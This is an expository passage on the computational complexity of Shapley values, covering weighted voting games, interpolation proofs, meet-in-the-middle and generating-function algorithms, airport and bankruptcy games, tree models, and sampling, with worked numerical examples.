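A polynomial-time method for a #P-complete problem would make every problem in #P and NP solvable in polynomial time. By a theorem of Seinosuke Toda, which Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra cite, the same would be true of the whole polynomial hierarchy. The hierarchy includes questions such as whether there is a plan that works against every reply, with any fixed number of further moves and replies.

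### A voter who counts solutions

Deng and Papadimitriou proved that computing the Shapley value in weighted voting games is #P-complete. Their proof turns a subset-sum problem into a voting game in which the number of solutions can be calculated from one voter's Shapley value.

1. Start with m positive whole numbers whose total M is even. The problem is to count the subsets that add up to the target K = M/2.
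2. Make each number the weight of one voter, and add a new voter with weight 1. The weights now total M + 1, and a coalition wins if it has more than half of this, which means K + 1 or more.
3. Suppose the new voter arrives when the predecessors have a total weight of P. The new voter is pivotal if P is less than K + 1 and P + 1 is at least K + 1. Since P is a whole number, it must be exactly K.
4. The new voter is therefore pivotal exactly when the predecessors solve the subset-sum problem. A solution with k numbers comes just before the new voter in k! × (m − k)! of the (m + 1)! orders.
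5. If every solution has the same number of members, k, the new voter's value is the number of solutions times k!(m − k)!/(m + 1)!. Dividing by this fraction gives the number of solutions.

Deng and Papadimitriou write the same fraction as (n − k)!(k − 1)!/n!, where n counts all the voters and k includes the new one.

With the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, the total is 10 and the target is 5. The game has voters with weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, plus a new voter with weight 1, and a coalition needs 6 of the 11 votes. The new voter is pivotal only when the weights of the voters before it sum to 5, so those voters must be {1, 4} or {2, 3}. Each pair can arrive in 2! orders, and the other two voters can follow in 2! orders, so each pair accounts for 4 of the 5! = 120 orders, or 1/30. The new voter's value is 2/30 = 1/15, and dividing it by 1/30 gives the number of solutions, 2.

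The other values in this game are 2/5 for the voter with weight 4, 7/30 each for the voters with weights 3 and 2, and 1/15 for the original voter with weight 1. We can find all of these by hand because there are only five voters. For a game with five hundred voters, a polynomial-time method for the Shapley value would also let us count the subsets of 499 numbers that add up to a target. That count could have well over a hundred digits.

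### When solutions differ in size

The last step of the proof needs all solutions to have the same number of members, because otherwise two different numbers of solutions can give the same value. With the numbers 5, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 and a target of 6, there are six solutions. Three consist of the 5 and a 1, and the other three consist of both 2s and two of the 1s. With the numbers 4, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 and a target of 7, there are eight solutions, each with one 4, one 2 and one 1. A solution with two or four members contributes 1/105 to the new voter's value, and a solution with three members contributes 1/140. The value is therefore 6/105 in the first case and 8/140 in the second, and both equal 2/35.

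Deng and Papadimitriou restrict the proof to subset-sum problems in which all solutions have the same size, and observe that counting the solutions is still #P-complete. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra explain why this restriction doesn't make counting easier. They start from exact cover, where the task is to choose sets from a collection of three-element sets so that every element is in exactly one chosen set. If there are 3k elements, every solution has exactly k sets. Counting these solutions is #P-complete.

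The standard translation from exact cover to subset sum writes each set as a number with one digit per element. Take six elements and the sets {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {1, 2, 4} and {3, 5, 6}. The numbers are 111000, 000111, 110100 and 001011, and the target is 111111. The first two numbers add up to the target, and so do the last two. These pairs correspond to the two exact covers. With ten or more sets a column could carry, so the translation uses a base larger than ten. Each solution has as many numbers as its cover has sets, so all solutions have the same size when the sets do, as they do here.

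The division in the last step also requires us to remember m and k from the original problem. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra found a translation that avoids this. They first enlarge each exact-cover problem to one of a few standard sizes without changing the number of solutions. The possible answers for different sizes fall into ranges that do not overlap, so we can tell the size from the number of pivotal orders. They also proved that no translation can make the number of pivotal orders equal to the number of solutions. The number of pivotal orders is always even with four or more voters and at most 6 with three or fewer, so it can never be 7. For the Banzhaf value, a translation can make the corresponding count equal to the number of solutions.

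### Several values instead of one

Later proofs remove the equal-size condition by using several Shapley values. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (Standke, Gatterbauer and Kimelfeld, 2026) studies how much each column of a table matters for the ranking of its rows, and one of its proofs uses a packing game. The players are ℓ items of various weights and a knapsack with a limited capacity. A coalition earns 1 if it contains the knapsack and the knapsack can hold all the coalition's items.

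The knapsack adds 1 on arrival if all the items already there fit, and otherwise nothing. If s_k is the number of sets of k items that fit, its value is

φ = Σ s_k × k!(ℓ − k)!/(ℓ + 1)!, summed over k from 0 to ℓ.

This is one equation with ℓ + 1 unknowns, s₀ to s_ℓ. To get more equations, Standke and colleagues add j items that are each too heavy for the knapsack. The s_k stay the same because no set containing a heavy item fits. The fractions change to k!(ℓ + j − k)!/(ℓ + j + 1)! because the knapsack now has to arrive before all the heavy items. Taking j from 0 to ℓ gives ℓ + 1 equations, which have exactly one solution by a known result about tables of factorials. Solving them gives every s_k, and the s_k add up to the number of sets that fit. Mathematicians call this technique interpolation.

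The same technique works for voting games. A voter whose weight equals the quota wins alone, so nobody who arrives afterwards can be pivotal. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra use such voters to enlarge a game without changing how many coalitions each original player can swing. Adding such voters to the two examples with six numbers changes the value of the voter with weight 1 as follows.

| Numbers | Solutions | No extra voters | One extra voter | Two extra voters |
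|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 2/35 | 1/35 | 1/60 |
| 4, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 8 | 2/35 | 1/35 | 1/63 |

Two extra voters are enough to separate the two cases, but one is not. With two, the values differ by 1/1,260, so the technique needs exact or very accurate values. For six numbers, the values of seven games, with zero to six extra voters, always determine the count. A polynomial-time method for computing one Shapley value would still give a polynomial-time method for counting, since it would only have to run m + 1 times for m numbers.

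Standke and colleagues apply interpolation to a second game, one without weights. Its players are yes-or-no variables, and its description is a list of conditions such as "1 or 2" and "1 or 3". A coalition earns 1 if every condition includes at least one of its members. A new player added to every condition makes any failing coalition succeed and adds nothing to one that already succeeds, so its value depends on how many coalitions fail. With the two conditions above, the failing coalitions are the empty one, {2} and {3}, and the new player's value is 6/24 + 2/24 + 2/24 = 5/12. Counting the coalitions that meet such a list of conditions is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in #P, so by interpolation computing the value is #P-hard too.

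The proof that voting games are hard depends on very large weights. In the translation from exact cover, the weights have one digit for each element, so they grow longer as the problem grows. Real voting bodies seldom have weights like this, and fast methods exist when the weights are small. The game of conditions matters because it is hard even though it has no weights.

### Is the value zero?

Matsui and Matsui (1998), in *NP-completeness for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games*, proved that even deciding whether a voter's value is above zero is NP-complete. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, and so would prove that P equals NP.

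This proof uses the same game as Deng and Papadimitriou. The new voter with weight 1 has a positive value exactly when some subset of the numbers adds up to exactly the target. With the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, the voter's value is 1/15. With 2, 4 and 4, the target is 5, which no subset of even numbers can reach, so the value is zero. This case is easy to settle, but nobody knows a quick way to tell in general whether such a subset exists. The proof doesn't need the equal-size condition, because a solution of any size makes the value positive.

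Leaving out voters with tiny weights does not remove the difficulty, because Matsui and Matsui also proved that deciding whether the largest voter has a higher value than the second largest is NP-complete. They treat the original numbers, whose sum is M, as voters' weights, add two voters with weights M + 1 and M, and set the quota at 3M/2 + 1. A group of the original voters wins with the larger new voter but loses with the smaller one only if the group's total weight is exactly M/2. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, the new voters have weights 11 and 10, the quota is 16, and the new voters' values differ by 1/15. If no subset of the numbers added up to M/2, the two values would be equal.

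These results also rule out some approximations. *Computational Complexity of Weighted Threshold Games*, by Elkind, Goldberg and colleagues, notes that no polynomial-time method can come within a constant factor of the Shapley value unless P equals NP. An estimate guaranteed to lie between half and twice the true value is zero exactly when the true value is zero, so it would answer Matsui and Matsui's question. An estimate that may be off by a fixed amount, such as 0.01, does not have to distinguish zero from a small positive value.

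Comparing a player's Shapley values in two games is about as hard as computing them. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra consider an airline that has to choose between two alliances, each of which decides by weighted voting, and wants to know where it would have more power. They proved that this problem is complete for a class called PP, whose problems ask whether more than half of all candidate solutions pass a test. A polynomial-time method for PP would also give one for #P, and so for computing the values.

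### Splitting the voters in half

These results link one problem to others, but none of them gives a minimum number of steps. A polynomial-time method for weighted voting games would make every problem in #P solvable in polynomial time. Few researchers expect this, because the class contains thousands of problems that people have tried to solve for decades, but nobody has proved it impossible. Proving that P differs from NP would rule out such a method, since a fast way to compute the value would also decide whether the value is zero.

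Even if no polynomial-time method exists, the work need not grow like 2ⁿ. Klinz and Woeginger (2005), in *Faster algorithms for computing power indices in weighted voting games*, used a method that splits the voters into two halves and takes about 2^(n/2) steps, times a polynomial factor.

In the earlier example, the voters have weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the new voter needs predecessors whose weights total 5. We put 1 and 2 in one half, and 3 and 4 in the other. The second half has four subsets, with totals 0, 3, 4 and 7. For each subset of the first half, we look in this list for the total that brings the sum to 5.

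| Subset of the first half | Total | Needed from the second half | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | None |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | None |

The two matches are the two solutions. The method lists eight subsets, four from each half, instead of all sixteen. If a voter's weight is larger than 1, the predecessors' total can be anything from the quota minus that weight to one less than the quota. Sorting the second list by total makes it quick to count the entries that bring the combined total into this range. The subset form also needs the size of each predecessor group, so the method keeps a separate list for each number of members.

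For sixty voters, each half has 2³⁰ subsets, or about a billion, while the whole group has more than a billion billion. Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, state that Klinz and Woeginger's method takes on the order of n² × 2^(n/2) steps. Meglicki (2010), in *Generating functions partitioning algorithm for computing power indices in weighted voting games*, reduced this to n × 2^(n/2). At a billion steps a second, Meglicki's method would take about a minute for sixty voters, compared with more than 36 years for 2ⁿ steps.

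Splitting the voters works because a coalition's weight is the sum of the weights of its two parts, so the method never has to put most coalitions together. This shortcut isn't possible in a black-box game, where an exact method must look at every coalition.

The method still takes exponential time, since adding two voters doubles the work. With a hundred voters it needs about 10¹⁷ steps, which would take more than three years at a billion a second, and each of its two lists would fill about nine petabytes. But it shows that exponential-time methods can differ greatly in running time, and nobody has proved that even 2^(n/2) steps are necessary.

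### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, researchers could support an exponential bound with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which assumes that 3-SAT takes exponential time in its number of variables, n. A standard translation turns a 3-SAT problem into a subset-sum problem with two numbers for each variable and two for each condition, so if the number of conditions is proportional to n, the total count of numbers is too. Either the proof by Deng and Papadimitriou or the interpolation technique then turns the numbers into voters. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to compute the Shapley value exactly in weighted voting games therefore also had to grow exponentially with the number of voters.

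OpenAI's method for 3-SAT refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another such method, where 2^o(n) means 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n. A computer can check a Lean 4 version of Anthropic's proof. Both algorithms count the solutions as well as finding out whether there are any, so the argument about Shapley values can't be saved by assuming that only the counting version of 3-SAT takes exponential time.

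Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, also describes a simplified proof by Shiva Kintali. For any fixed ε > 0, it gives a method that solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps times a polynomial factor. Cook notes that whether P equals NP is still unknown, since 3-SAT may still take more than polynomial time.

The refutation removes the conditional argument for an exponential bound, but weighted voting is still #P-complete because that proof never used the hypothesis. The refutation also doesn't by itself provide a faster method for voting games. To use a 3-SAT algorithm on a voting game, we have to translate in the opposite direction, from numbers to conditions, which makes the problem much larger.

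Suppose there are n voters whose weights have n binary digits each. To express that the chosen voters' weights add up to a particular total, the formula has to describe n additions of about n digits each. Every digit of every running total needs its own variable, so the formula has about n² variables. An algorithm that takes 2 to a power smaller than the number of variables may therefore still take far more than 2^(n/2) steps. For a hundred voters with hundred-digit weights, the formula has at least 10,000 variables. An algorithm that took only 2^(N/100) steps on N variables would need at least 2¹⁰⁰ steps here, while splitting the voters in half takes about 2⁵⁰.

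The new algorithms are also far from practical. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm does anything other than try every possibility. For the version in the main text, the threshold is 2^(10¹⁰) variables. For a second version, in an appendix, it is 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the conditions in the formula). That number has 39,457 digits, so no computer could store an input that large. The calculation applies only to OpenAI's algorithm, but it shows that a method can be proven to beat exponential growth eventually and still make no difference to any problem people could write down.

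### Answers too long to write

In a weighted voting game, every Shapley value is short to write down, because it is a number of orders divided by n!, and with 60 players n! has only 82 digits. Lyu and Peng (2026), in *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression*, found a game with a short description whose Shapley values are not always short.

Nearest-neighbour regression predicts a number, such as the price of a house, by averaging the numbers attached to the most similar known examples. In the weighted version, closer examples count for more. As in the games that Yang and colleagues study, the players are the training examples. Lyu and Peng define a coalition's worth as the negative of its prediction error on one test case, and consider two ways of measuring that error.

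If the worth uses the absolute error, computing an exact Shapley value is #P-hard even when all the examples have equal weight, provided that the average includes every example in the coalition and the numbers to be averaged can be large. Extremely accurate approximation is also hard. For N examples, no deterministic polynomial-time method can guarantee an error of at most 1/(2N² × 2ᴺ) unless every problem in #P can be solved in polynomial time.

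Lyu and Peng prove, without any assumption, an exponential bound for the squared error. For every n ≥ 18, they construct a game with n + 1 training examples, each labelled 0 or 1, and weights of at most n binary digits. One example's Shapley value in this game, written as a fraction in lowest terms, has a denominator of at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ binary digits. With 41 examples, the weights and labels take up about 210 bytes, but the denominator takes up at least 68 gigabytes. Any method that writes out the exact fraction in binary therefore takes exponential time.

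Such long answers are possible because a weighted average divides by the total weight of the examples in the coalition, so the fractions that the Shapley value adds up, one for each coalition, can have different denominators. The sum of fractions with small denominators can have a much larger one, as in 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 = 247/210. If n examples have weights 1, 2, 4, ..., 2ⁿ⁻¹, their coalitions have every total weight from 1 to 2ⁿ − 1, including every prime in that range. The product of those primes has on the order of 2ⁿ binary digits.

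The difficulty disappears if we don't need the exact fraction. Lyu and Peng prove that a computer can find the value in their construction to within 2⁻ⁿ in polynomial time. For the game with 41 examples, the error is less than one trillionth.

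## For which games can the exact value be computed quickly?

A game among a hundred cities can be described by a short list of the incomes from the roads between them, and a game among a hundred voters by a short list of their weights. Each game has about 10³⁰ coalitions. Deng and Papadimitriou proved that the Shapley value is easy to compute for the road game and #P-complete for the voting game. An exact method is fast when the game's description lets it handle many coalitions at once, which can happen in several ways.

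### Adding up small games

The Shapley value is additive, so if a game is a sum of small games, we can value each one separately and add up the results. In the road game, each road is a small game between the two cities it connects. Either city is equally likely to arrive second and complete the pair, so each gets half of that road's income.

The three-player game is a road game with individual worths added. Each player gets what they make alone plus half the worth of two roads worth 6 each, which directly gives the values 18, 12 and 6.

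Even when a game's Shapley value is easy to compute, other questions about the game can be hard. Suppose the road between A and B earns 10, the road between C and D earns 10, and each of the four roads between the two pairs loses 1. Every city's value is 5 − ½ − ½ = 4. A and B get 8 together but could make 10 without the others, so the division is unstable. Deng and Papadimitriou proved that if a road game has any stable division, the Shapley value is stable. If no road loses money, the Shapley value is always stable, but when some roads do, deciding whether a game has no stable division is NP-complete.

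Roads can give value only to pairs of players. In *Marginal Contribution Nets*, Ieong and Shoham describe a game by a list of rules, each of which gives a value to a pattern of players. A coalition's worth is the sum of the values of the rules it matches. Suppose one rule gives 5 to coalitions that contain both a and b, and another gives 2 to coalitions that contain b. Then b alone is worth 2, and a and b together are worth 7. The players named in a rule of this kind share its value equally, as in a unanimity game, so a gets 2.5 and b gets 2.5 + 2 = 4.5.

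A pattern can also require certain players to be absent. Suppose a rule with value c applies when p particular players are present and m others are absent. Its contribution to the Shapley values is

If a rule adds c to the value of every coalition that contains p specified players and none of m others, it contributes (p − 1)! m! / (p + m)! × c to the Shapley value of each player who must be present, and −p! (m − 1)! / (p + m)! × c to that of each player who must be absent.

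Only the relative order of these p + m players matters, and they can arrive in (p + m)! orders. A required player switches the rule on by arriving after the other required players and before all the excluded ones, which happens in (p − 1)! m! orders. An excluded player switches it off by arriving after all the required players and before the other excluded ones, which happens in p! (m − 1)! orders. The contributions add up to zero because the rule doesn't apply to the full group, which includes the excluded players.

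Allowing rules to require that some players be absent can make a description much shorter. Suppose a game has twenty players and every non-empty coalition earns 1. If rules can only require players to be present, the description takes more than a million rules, because many of them are needed to correct for double counting. Twenty rules are enough when they can also require absence. The first gives 1 to coalitions with player 1, the second gives 1 to coalitions with player 2 but not player 1, the third gives 1 to coalitions with player 3 but neither of the first two, and so on. In the same game with three players, player 1 gets 1 from the first rule, −1/2 from the second and −1/6 from the third, for a total of 1/3. The other two players also get 1/3 each.

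Ieong and Shoham apply this to a model of recommendation systems by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a group is worth the number of different products its members know about. Each product can be treated as a separate game in which a group earns 1 if at least one member knows the product, so the people who know it share the 1 equally. Someone who knows three products, one known to nobody else, one known to one other person, and one known to nine others, has a value of 1 + 1/2 + 1/10 = 1.6.

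The calculation takes time proportional to the length of the rules. Such rules can describe every game, but some games need a list about as long as the full table of worths. Each pattern must also specify only which players are present and which are absent. If a pattern such as "(1 or 2) and (1 or 3)" were allowed, a single rule could describe the game of conditions that Standke and colleagues proved #P-hard.

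If a game is a sum of smaller games, those with few players don't need formulas. Ieong and Shoham describe a method by Conitzer and Sandholm that uses a separate table of worths for each smaller game. For a hundred firms and 200 separate projects that each involve at most eight firms, the method needs at most 200 × 2⁸ = 51,200 worths.

### Counting kinds of players

Additivity doesn't help much when each player's contribution depends on the other players, as in Shapley's cornfield example. But the peasants in that example are interchangeable, so the landlord's value is the average of his n possible contributions.

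Suppose there are 99 peasants. The first 50 to work the field each add 1 to the crop, and the rest add nothing. The landlord's value is the average of 0, 1, 2, …, 50 and 49 more 50s, which is 37.25. The peasants share the remaining 12.75, or about 0.13 each.

The exact value can also be computed quickly when a game has many players of each of two kinds. The UN Security Council has five permanent members and ten elected ones. A resolution needs nine votes, including those of all the permanent members if we count an abstention as a no. The council has 32,768 coalitions, but the result depends only on how many members of each kind vote yes, which leaves 6 × 11 = 66 cases. An elected member is pivotal only if the members who arrive before it are the five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members. There are 84 such groups, and each has probability 8! × 6!/15! = 1/45,045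 of being the group that arrives before it, so an elected member's value is 84/45,045, or about 0.19 percent. The ten elected members together have less than 2 percent, and each permanent member has about 19.6 percent.

The number of cases grows quickly with the number of kinds. With 100 players, two kinds of fifty players each give 51² = 2,601 cases, while ten kinds of ten players each give 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion. If no two players are interchangeable, every coalition is a separate case.

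Shapley found a way around this for large groups of small players, but it gives an approximation. He divides the cornfield among many owners, each of whom also supplies some labour. A coalition with a fraction s of the land and an amount ℓ of labour produces s × f(ℓ), where f(ℓ) is the crop that ℓ units of labour would raise on the whole field. Let A be the average height of the curve f as a fraction of its final height. A player's share of the crop is then roughly

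A × (the player's share of the land) + (1 − A) × (the player's share of the labour).

If the crop grows as the square root of the labour, A is 2/3. A player with 10 percent of the land and 4 percent of the labour gets about 8 percent of the crop.

### Paying for a runway

*A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (Littlechild and Owen, 1973) gives a formula for games in which serving a group costs as much as serving its most expensive member. As the survey *Airport Problems* (2014) explains, sharing the cost of a runway is such a game because a runway long enough for one plane also serves every plane that needs a shorter one.

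Suppose three planes, A, B and C, need runways that cost 6, 12 and 20. We can split the runway into three sections and treat each as a separate game.

| Section | Cost | Planes that use it | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | A, B and C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 6 | B and C | | 3 | 3 |
| Third | 8 | C | | | 8 |
| Total | 20 | | 2 | 5 | 13 |

When the planes arrive in random order, the first plane that needs a section pays for it, and later planes use it for free. A section's users are equally likely to arrive first, so on average they share its cost equally. For its users, each section is the game in which every non-empty coalition earns 1, with the section's cost in place of the earnings. We can check B's share directly. B pays 12 if it arrives first, which has probability 1/3, and 6 if only A has arrived before it, which has probability 1/6. Otherwise it pays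 nothing, so its average is 4 + 1 = 5.

Littlechild and Owen found that an earlier proposal for setting landing charges produces exactly these payments. The players can also be individual landings. Suppose the three runway lengths cost 6, 12 and 20 million dollars, and the airport expects 1,000 landings by small planes, 300 by medium ones and 100 by large ones. All 1,400 landings share the first 6 million, the 400 medium and large ones share the next 6 million, and the 100 large ones share the last 8 million. The charge per landing is about $4,286 for small planes, $19,286 for medium ones and $99,286 for large ones. Once the costs are sorted, the calculation needs one division and one addition for each runway length.

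The needs can also branch, as when farmers share an irrigation ditch that splits to reach their land. Each farmer uses the sections between their own land and the source. The users of each section again share its cost equally, and each farmer pays the sum of their shares.

### Counting voters by number and weight

A weighted voting game doesn't split into such sections, and all the voters may have different weights, but we can still count all coalitions with the same size and total weight together. This works because whether a coalition wins depends only on its total weight, and its coefficient in the subset form depends only on its size.

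In the earlier game with weights 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a quota of 6, the voter with weight 4 is pivotal if the weights of the voters who arrive before it total between 2 and 5. The table gives the number of coalitions of the other four voters for each size and total weight, leaving out totals of 6 or more.

| Members | Total 0 | Total 1 | Total 2 | Total 3 | Total 4 | Total 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
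| 0 | 1 | | | | | |
| 1 | | 2 | 1 | 1 | | |
| 2 | | | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | | | | | 1 | 1 |

Two coalitions of one voter, six of two voters and two of three voters have total weights from 2 to 5. The probability that a given coalition is exactly the set of voters who arrive before the voter with weight 4 is 1/20 if it has one or three members and 1/30 if it has two. That voter's value is therefore 2/20 + 6/30 + 2/20 = 2/5.

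To build the table, we start with the empty coalition and add the voters one at a time. Adding a voter of weight w increases the number of coalitions with k members and total weight j by the previous number with k − 1 members and total weight j − w, because the new voter can join each of those. Each new voter requires only one addition per cell.

Mathematicians write the same procedure as a product of polynomials, a technique called a generating function. Each other voter contributes a factor 1 + y xʷ, where w is that voter's weight. In multiplying out the product, we choose either the 1, which leaves the voter out, or the y xʷ, which puts the voter in. The power of y then counts the members and the power of x adds up their weights. For weights 1, 1, 2 and 3, the product is

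(1 + yx)(1 + yx)(1 + yx²)(1 + yx³),

and the coefficient of y²x⁴, for example, is 2, as in the table. In general, if cᵢ(k, j) is the coefficient of yᵏxʲ in the product over all voters except i, the value of voter i with weight wᵢ and quota q is

φᵢ = Σ [k! (n − k − 1)! / n!] × cᵢ(k, j), summed over k from 0 to n − 1 and j from q − wᵢ to q − 1.

Kakimura and Terai credit this formula to Cantor. Mann and Shapley used it in *Values of Large Games, VI* (1962) to calculate the exact values for the Electoral College, a game with 51 players. Their results agreed with an earlier estimate from random sampling and showed a systematic bias in favour of the larger states.

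Matsui and Matsui, in *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games*, report the values for the 1990s, when a candidate needed 270 of the 538 electoral votes. They assume that all of a state's electors vote together.

| Electoral votes | Share of all votes | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | 10.04% | 10.81% |
| 33 | 6.13% | 6.30% |
| 21 | 3.90% | 3.91% |
| 18 | 3.35% | 3.33% |
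| 12 | 2.23% | 2.20% |
| 3 | 0.56% | 0.54% |

The bias is small. The largest state has about 8 percent more power than its share of the votes, and the smallest states have about 3 percent less.

The table for one state has 51 possible sizes and 270 possible totals, or 13,770 cells. Including the other fifty states takes fewer than 700,000 additions, whereas the one-pass algorithm's queries would take 71 years. A program by Ogawa calculated these values and two other measures of voting power in a few minutes on a workstation of the time.

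The Banzhaf value, one of the other measures, needs only the totals because it gives every coalition the same weight. Matsui and Matsui note that New York State courts have accepted it as a measure of power in weighted voting, and that many US counties hire specialists to do the calculations.

For one voter, the table takes on the order of n² × q steps. Building a new table for each voter multiplies this by n and repeats much of the work. We can instead build one table with all n voters and remove each voter in turn. To count the coalitions without a given voter, we subtract those that include the voter from the total. Each coalition we subtract is a smaller coalition with the voter added. Uno (2003), in *Efficient Computation of Power Indices for Weighted Majority Games*, reduced the time for all voters from n³ × q to n² × q steps. Kakimura and Terai (2025) reduced it to n × q × log q by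 multiplying the polynomials with the fast Fourier transform, a quick method for combining long lists of coefficients. Like earlier papers, they count an operation on an n-digit binary number as one step.

### Long weights

This method doesn't contradict the proof that weighted voting games are #P-complete, because polynomial time refers to the length of the input. Adding a digit to each weight barely lengthens the input but multiplies the number of columns in the table by ten. Computer scientists call such a running time pseudo-polynomial, because it is polynomial in the size of the weights but not in their number of digits.

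The table below shows the time for sixty voters at a billion steps a second, counting n² × q steps.

| Quota | Digits | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 4 milliseconds |
| 1,000,000 | 7 | 4 seconds |
| 10⁹ | 10 | 1 hour |
| 10¹² | 13 | 6 weeks |
| 10¹⁸ | 19 | 114,000 years |

The method that splits the voters into two halves takes about a minute for sixty voters, however large the weights are, so it becomes better than the table once the quota reaches roughly twenty million. The weights in the hardness proof have one digit per element, which makes them far too large for the table.

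Rounding large weights makes the table smaller but changes the game. Suppose three shareholders own 50, 50 and 1 shares, and a motion needs 51 shares to pass. Any two of them are enough, so each has a value of 1/3. If we round the holdings to the nearest ten, the third shareholder has no shares and a value of zero.

### Dividing a bankrupt estate

When a firm goes bankrupt, its creditors claim more than the money it has left, called the estate. In a bankruptcy game, a coalition of creditors is worth whatever is left of the estate after the other creditors take their full claims, or zero if nothing is left. *On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games* (Yamazaki and Matsui, 2025) applies the voting table to these games.

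Each creditor's value is their average payout under a rule for dividing estates that Barry O'Neill proposed in 1982. The creditors arrive in random order, and each takes their full claim until the money runs out. The amount a creditor collects in one order equals the value they add to the coalition in the reverse order. Both orders are equally likely, so the averages are the same.

Suppose the estate is $3 and the claims are $1, $2 and $3. As the creditors arrive, each dollar of the estate goes to the creditor whose claim brings the running total of claims up to that dollar. The second dollar, for example, goes to whoever raises the total from less than $2 to at least $2. This creditor is the pivotal voter in a game in which the claims are the weights and the quota is 2. Yamazaki and Matsui therefore compute the bankruptcy value by adding the voting values for every quota from 1 to the size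 of the estate.

| | Claim of 1 | Claim of 2 | Claim of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dollar | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Second dollar | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Third dollar | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Total | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 |

We can compute each creditor's value from one table that counts groups of the other creditors by size and total claim, instead of running the voting calculation once for every dollar. If the creditors who arrive before creditor i claim j in total from an estate E, creditor i collects the smaller of the full claim wᵢ and the remaining E − j. The calculation takes on the order of n² × E steps per creditor, which is faster than an earlier method by Haris Aziz, who had proved the problem #P-complete. It is pseudo-polynomial, so it needs claims in whole units and an estate that is not too large.

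In the example, each creditor gets half of their claim, as happens whenever the estate is half of the total claims. If we lay the claims end to end in order of arrival, the estate covers the first half of the line, and in the reverse order it covers the other half. A creditor's payments in the two orders therefore add up to the full claim, so they average half of it.

But a slightly smaller estate can make the problem hard. Suppose one creditor claims 1, every other claim is an even number, and the estate is half a unit less than half the total claims. Yamazaki and Matsui prove that deciding whether the creditor who claims 1 gets less than 1/2 is NP-complete. That creditor gets less than 1/2 exactly when the other creditors can be split into two groups with equal total claims.

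Yamazaki and Matsui also analyse a method of O'Neill's that works for claims that are not whole numbers. Each creditor in a group S is equally likely to arrive last. If creditor i does, i adds the smaller of wᵢ and v(S). If some other creditor j does, i gets the value i would have in the group without j. Thus

φᵢ(S) = (1/|S|) × [ min(wᵢ, v(S)) + Σ φᵢ(S without j) ], summed over all other members j of S.

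The method stores each group's values for reuse and skips groups worth nothing, leaving only those whose outsiders together claim less than the estate. Suppose forty creditors each claim between 100 and 120, and the estate is 250. Each remaining group then has at most two outsiders, because any three claim at least 300. That leaves 821 groups out of about a trillion. When the estate is more than half of the total claims, a second recursion by Yamazaki and Matsui, which starts from the money that creditors can collect by arriving first, involves fewer groups.

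### Decision trees and nearest neighbours

In machine learning, where the players are a model's input features or its training examples, computing exact values is generally feasible only for models with structure that an algorithm can exploit, as *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes. Decision trees are one example.

A decision tree sorts an input through a series of tests to an endpoint, or leaf, which holds a prediction. For a coalition of features, the tree's prediction is a sum over the leaves, so each leaf can be treated as a separate game. Only the features on the path to the leaf matter in that game, and a coalition's worth is a product with one factor per feature. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) explains that the coefficients of a product of factors 1 + γy, one for each feature, give the totals for coalitions of each size, as the voters' polynomial does. TreeSHAP, the standard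 method, takes on the order of T × L × D² steps for T trees with L leaves and depth D, according to Sarpong and Commey. For 500 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that is about 1.2 million steps. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) describes newer methods that evaluate an integral like Owen's instead. Computing the integrand at one point takes one multiplication per feature, and a leaf with six features on its path needs only three points for an exact answer.

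These values are exact for a particular way of filling in missing features, and different ways give different values when the features are correlated. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) points out that the most widely used version can give different explanations for two equivalent trees.

For weighted nearest-neighbour models, which average the K most similar training examples, Lyu and Peng group sets of examples by size and total weight, as the voting table does. With K = 5 and 100,000 examples, their method takes 8.5 seconds per test case, whereas the best earlier exact method for weighted regression takes on the order of 100,000⁵ = 10²⁵ steps. The time grows with the number of possible weights, so this method is also pseudo-polynomial. No exact method can avoid this in general, because the answers can be exponentially long.

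The same polynomials work when several models vote on a label and the label with the most votes wins. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (2026) uses them to compute each model's exact Shapley value. This value is never positive for a model that votes for a wrong label.

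## How well can a sample of orders stand in for all of them?

Many games have no structure that an algorithm can exploit, so an exact method has to query every coalition. But the Shapley value is a mean, so we can estimate it from a random sample. Just as a pollster estimates a city's average income by asking a few thousand randomly chosen people, we can draw a few thousand arrival orders at random and average each player's contribution across them.

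1. Draw one of the n! arrival orders, with all orders equally likely.
2. Go through the order from first to last. After each arrival, query the worth of the group so far and record the increase as the new player's contribution. This takes n queries.
3. Repeat the first two steps until there are m orders.
4. Estimate each player's value as the average of that player's m contributions.

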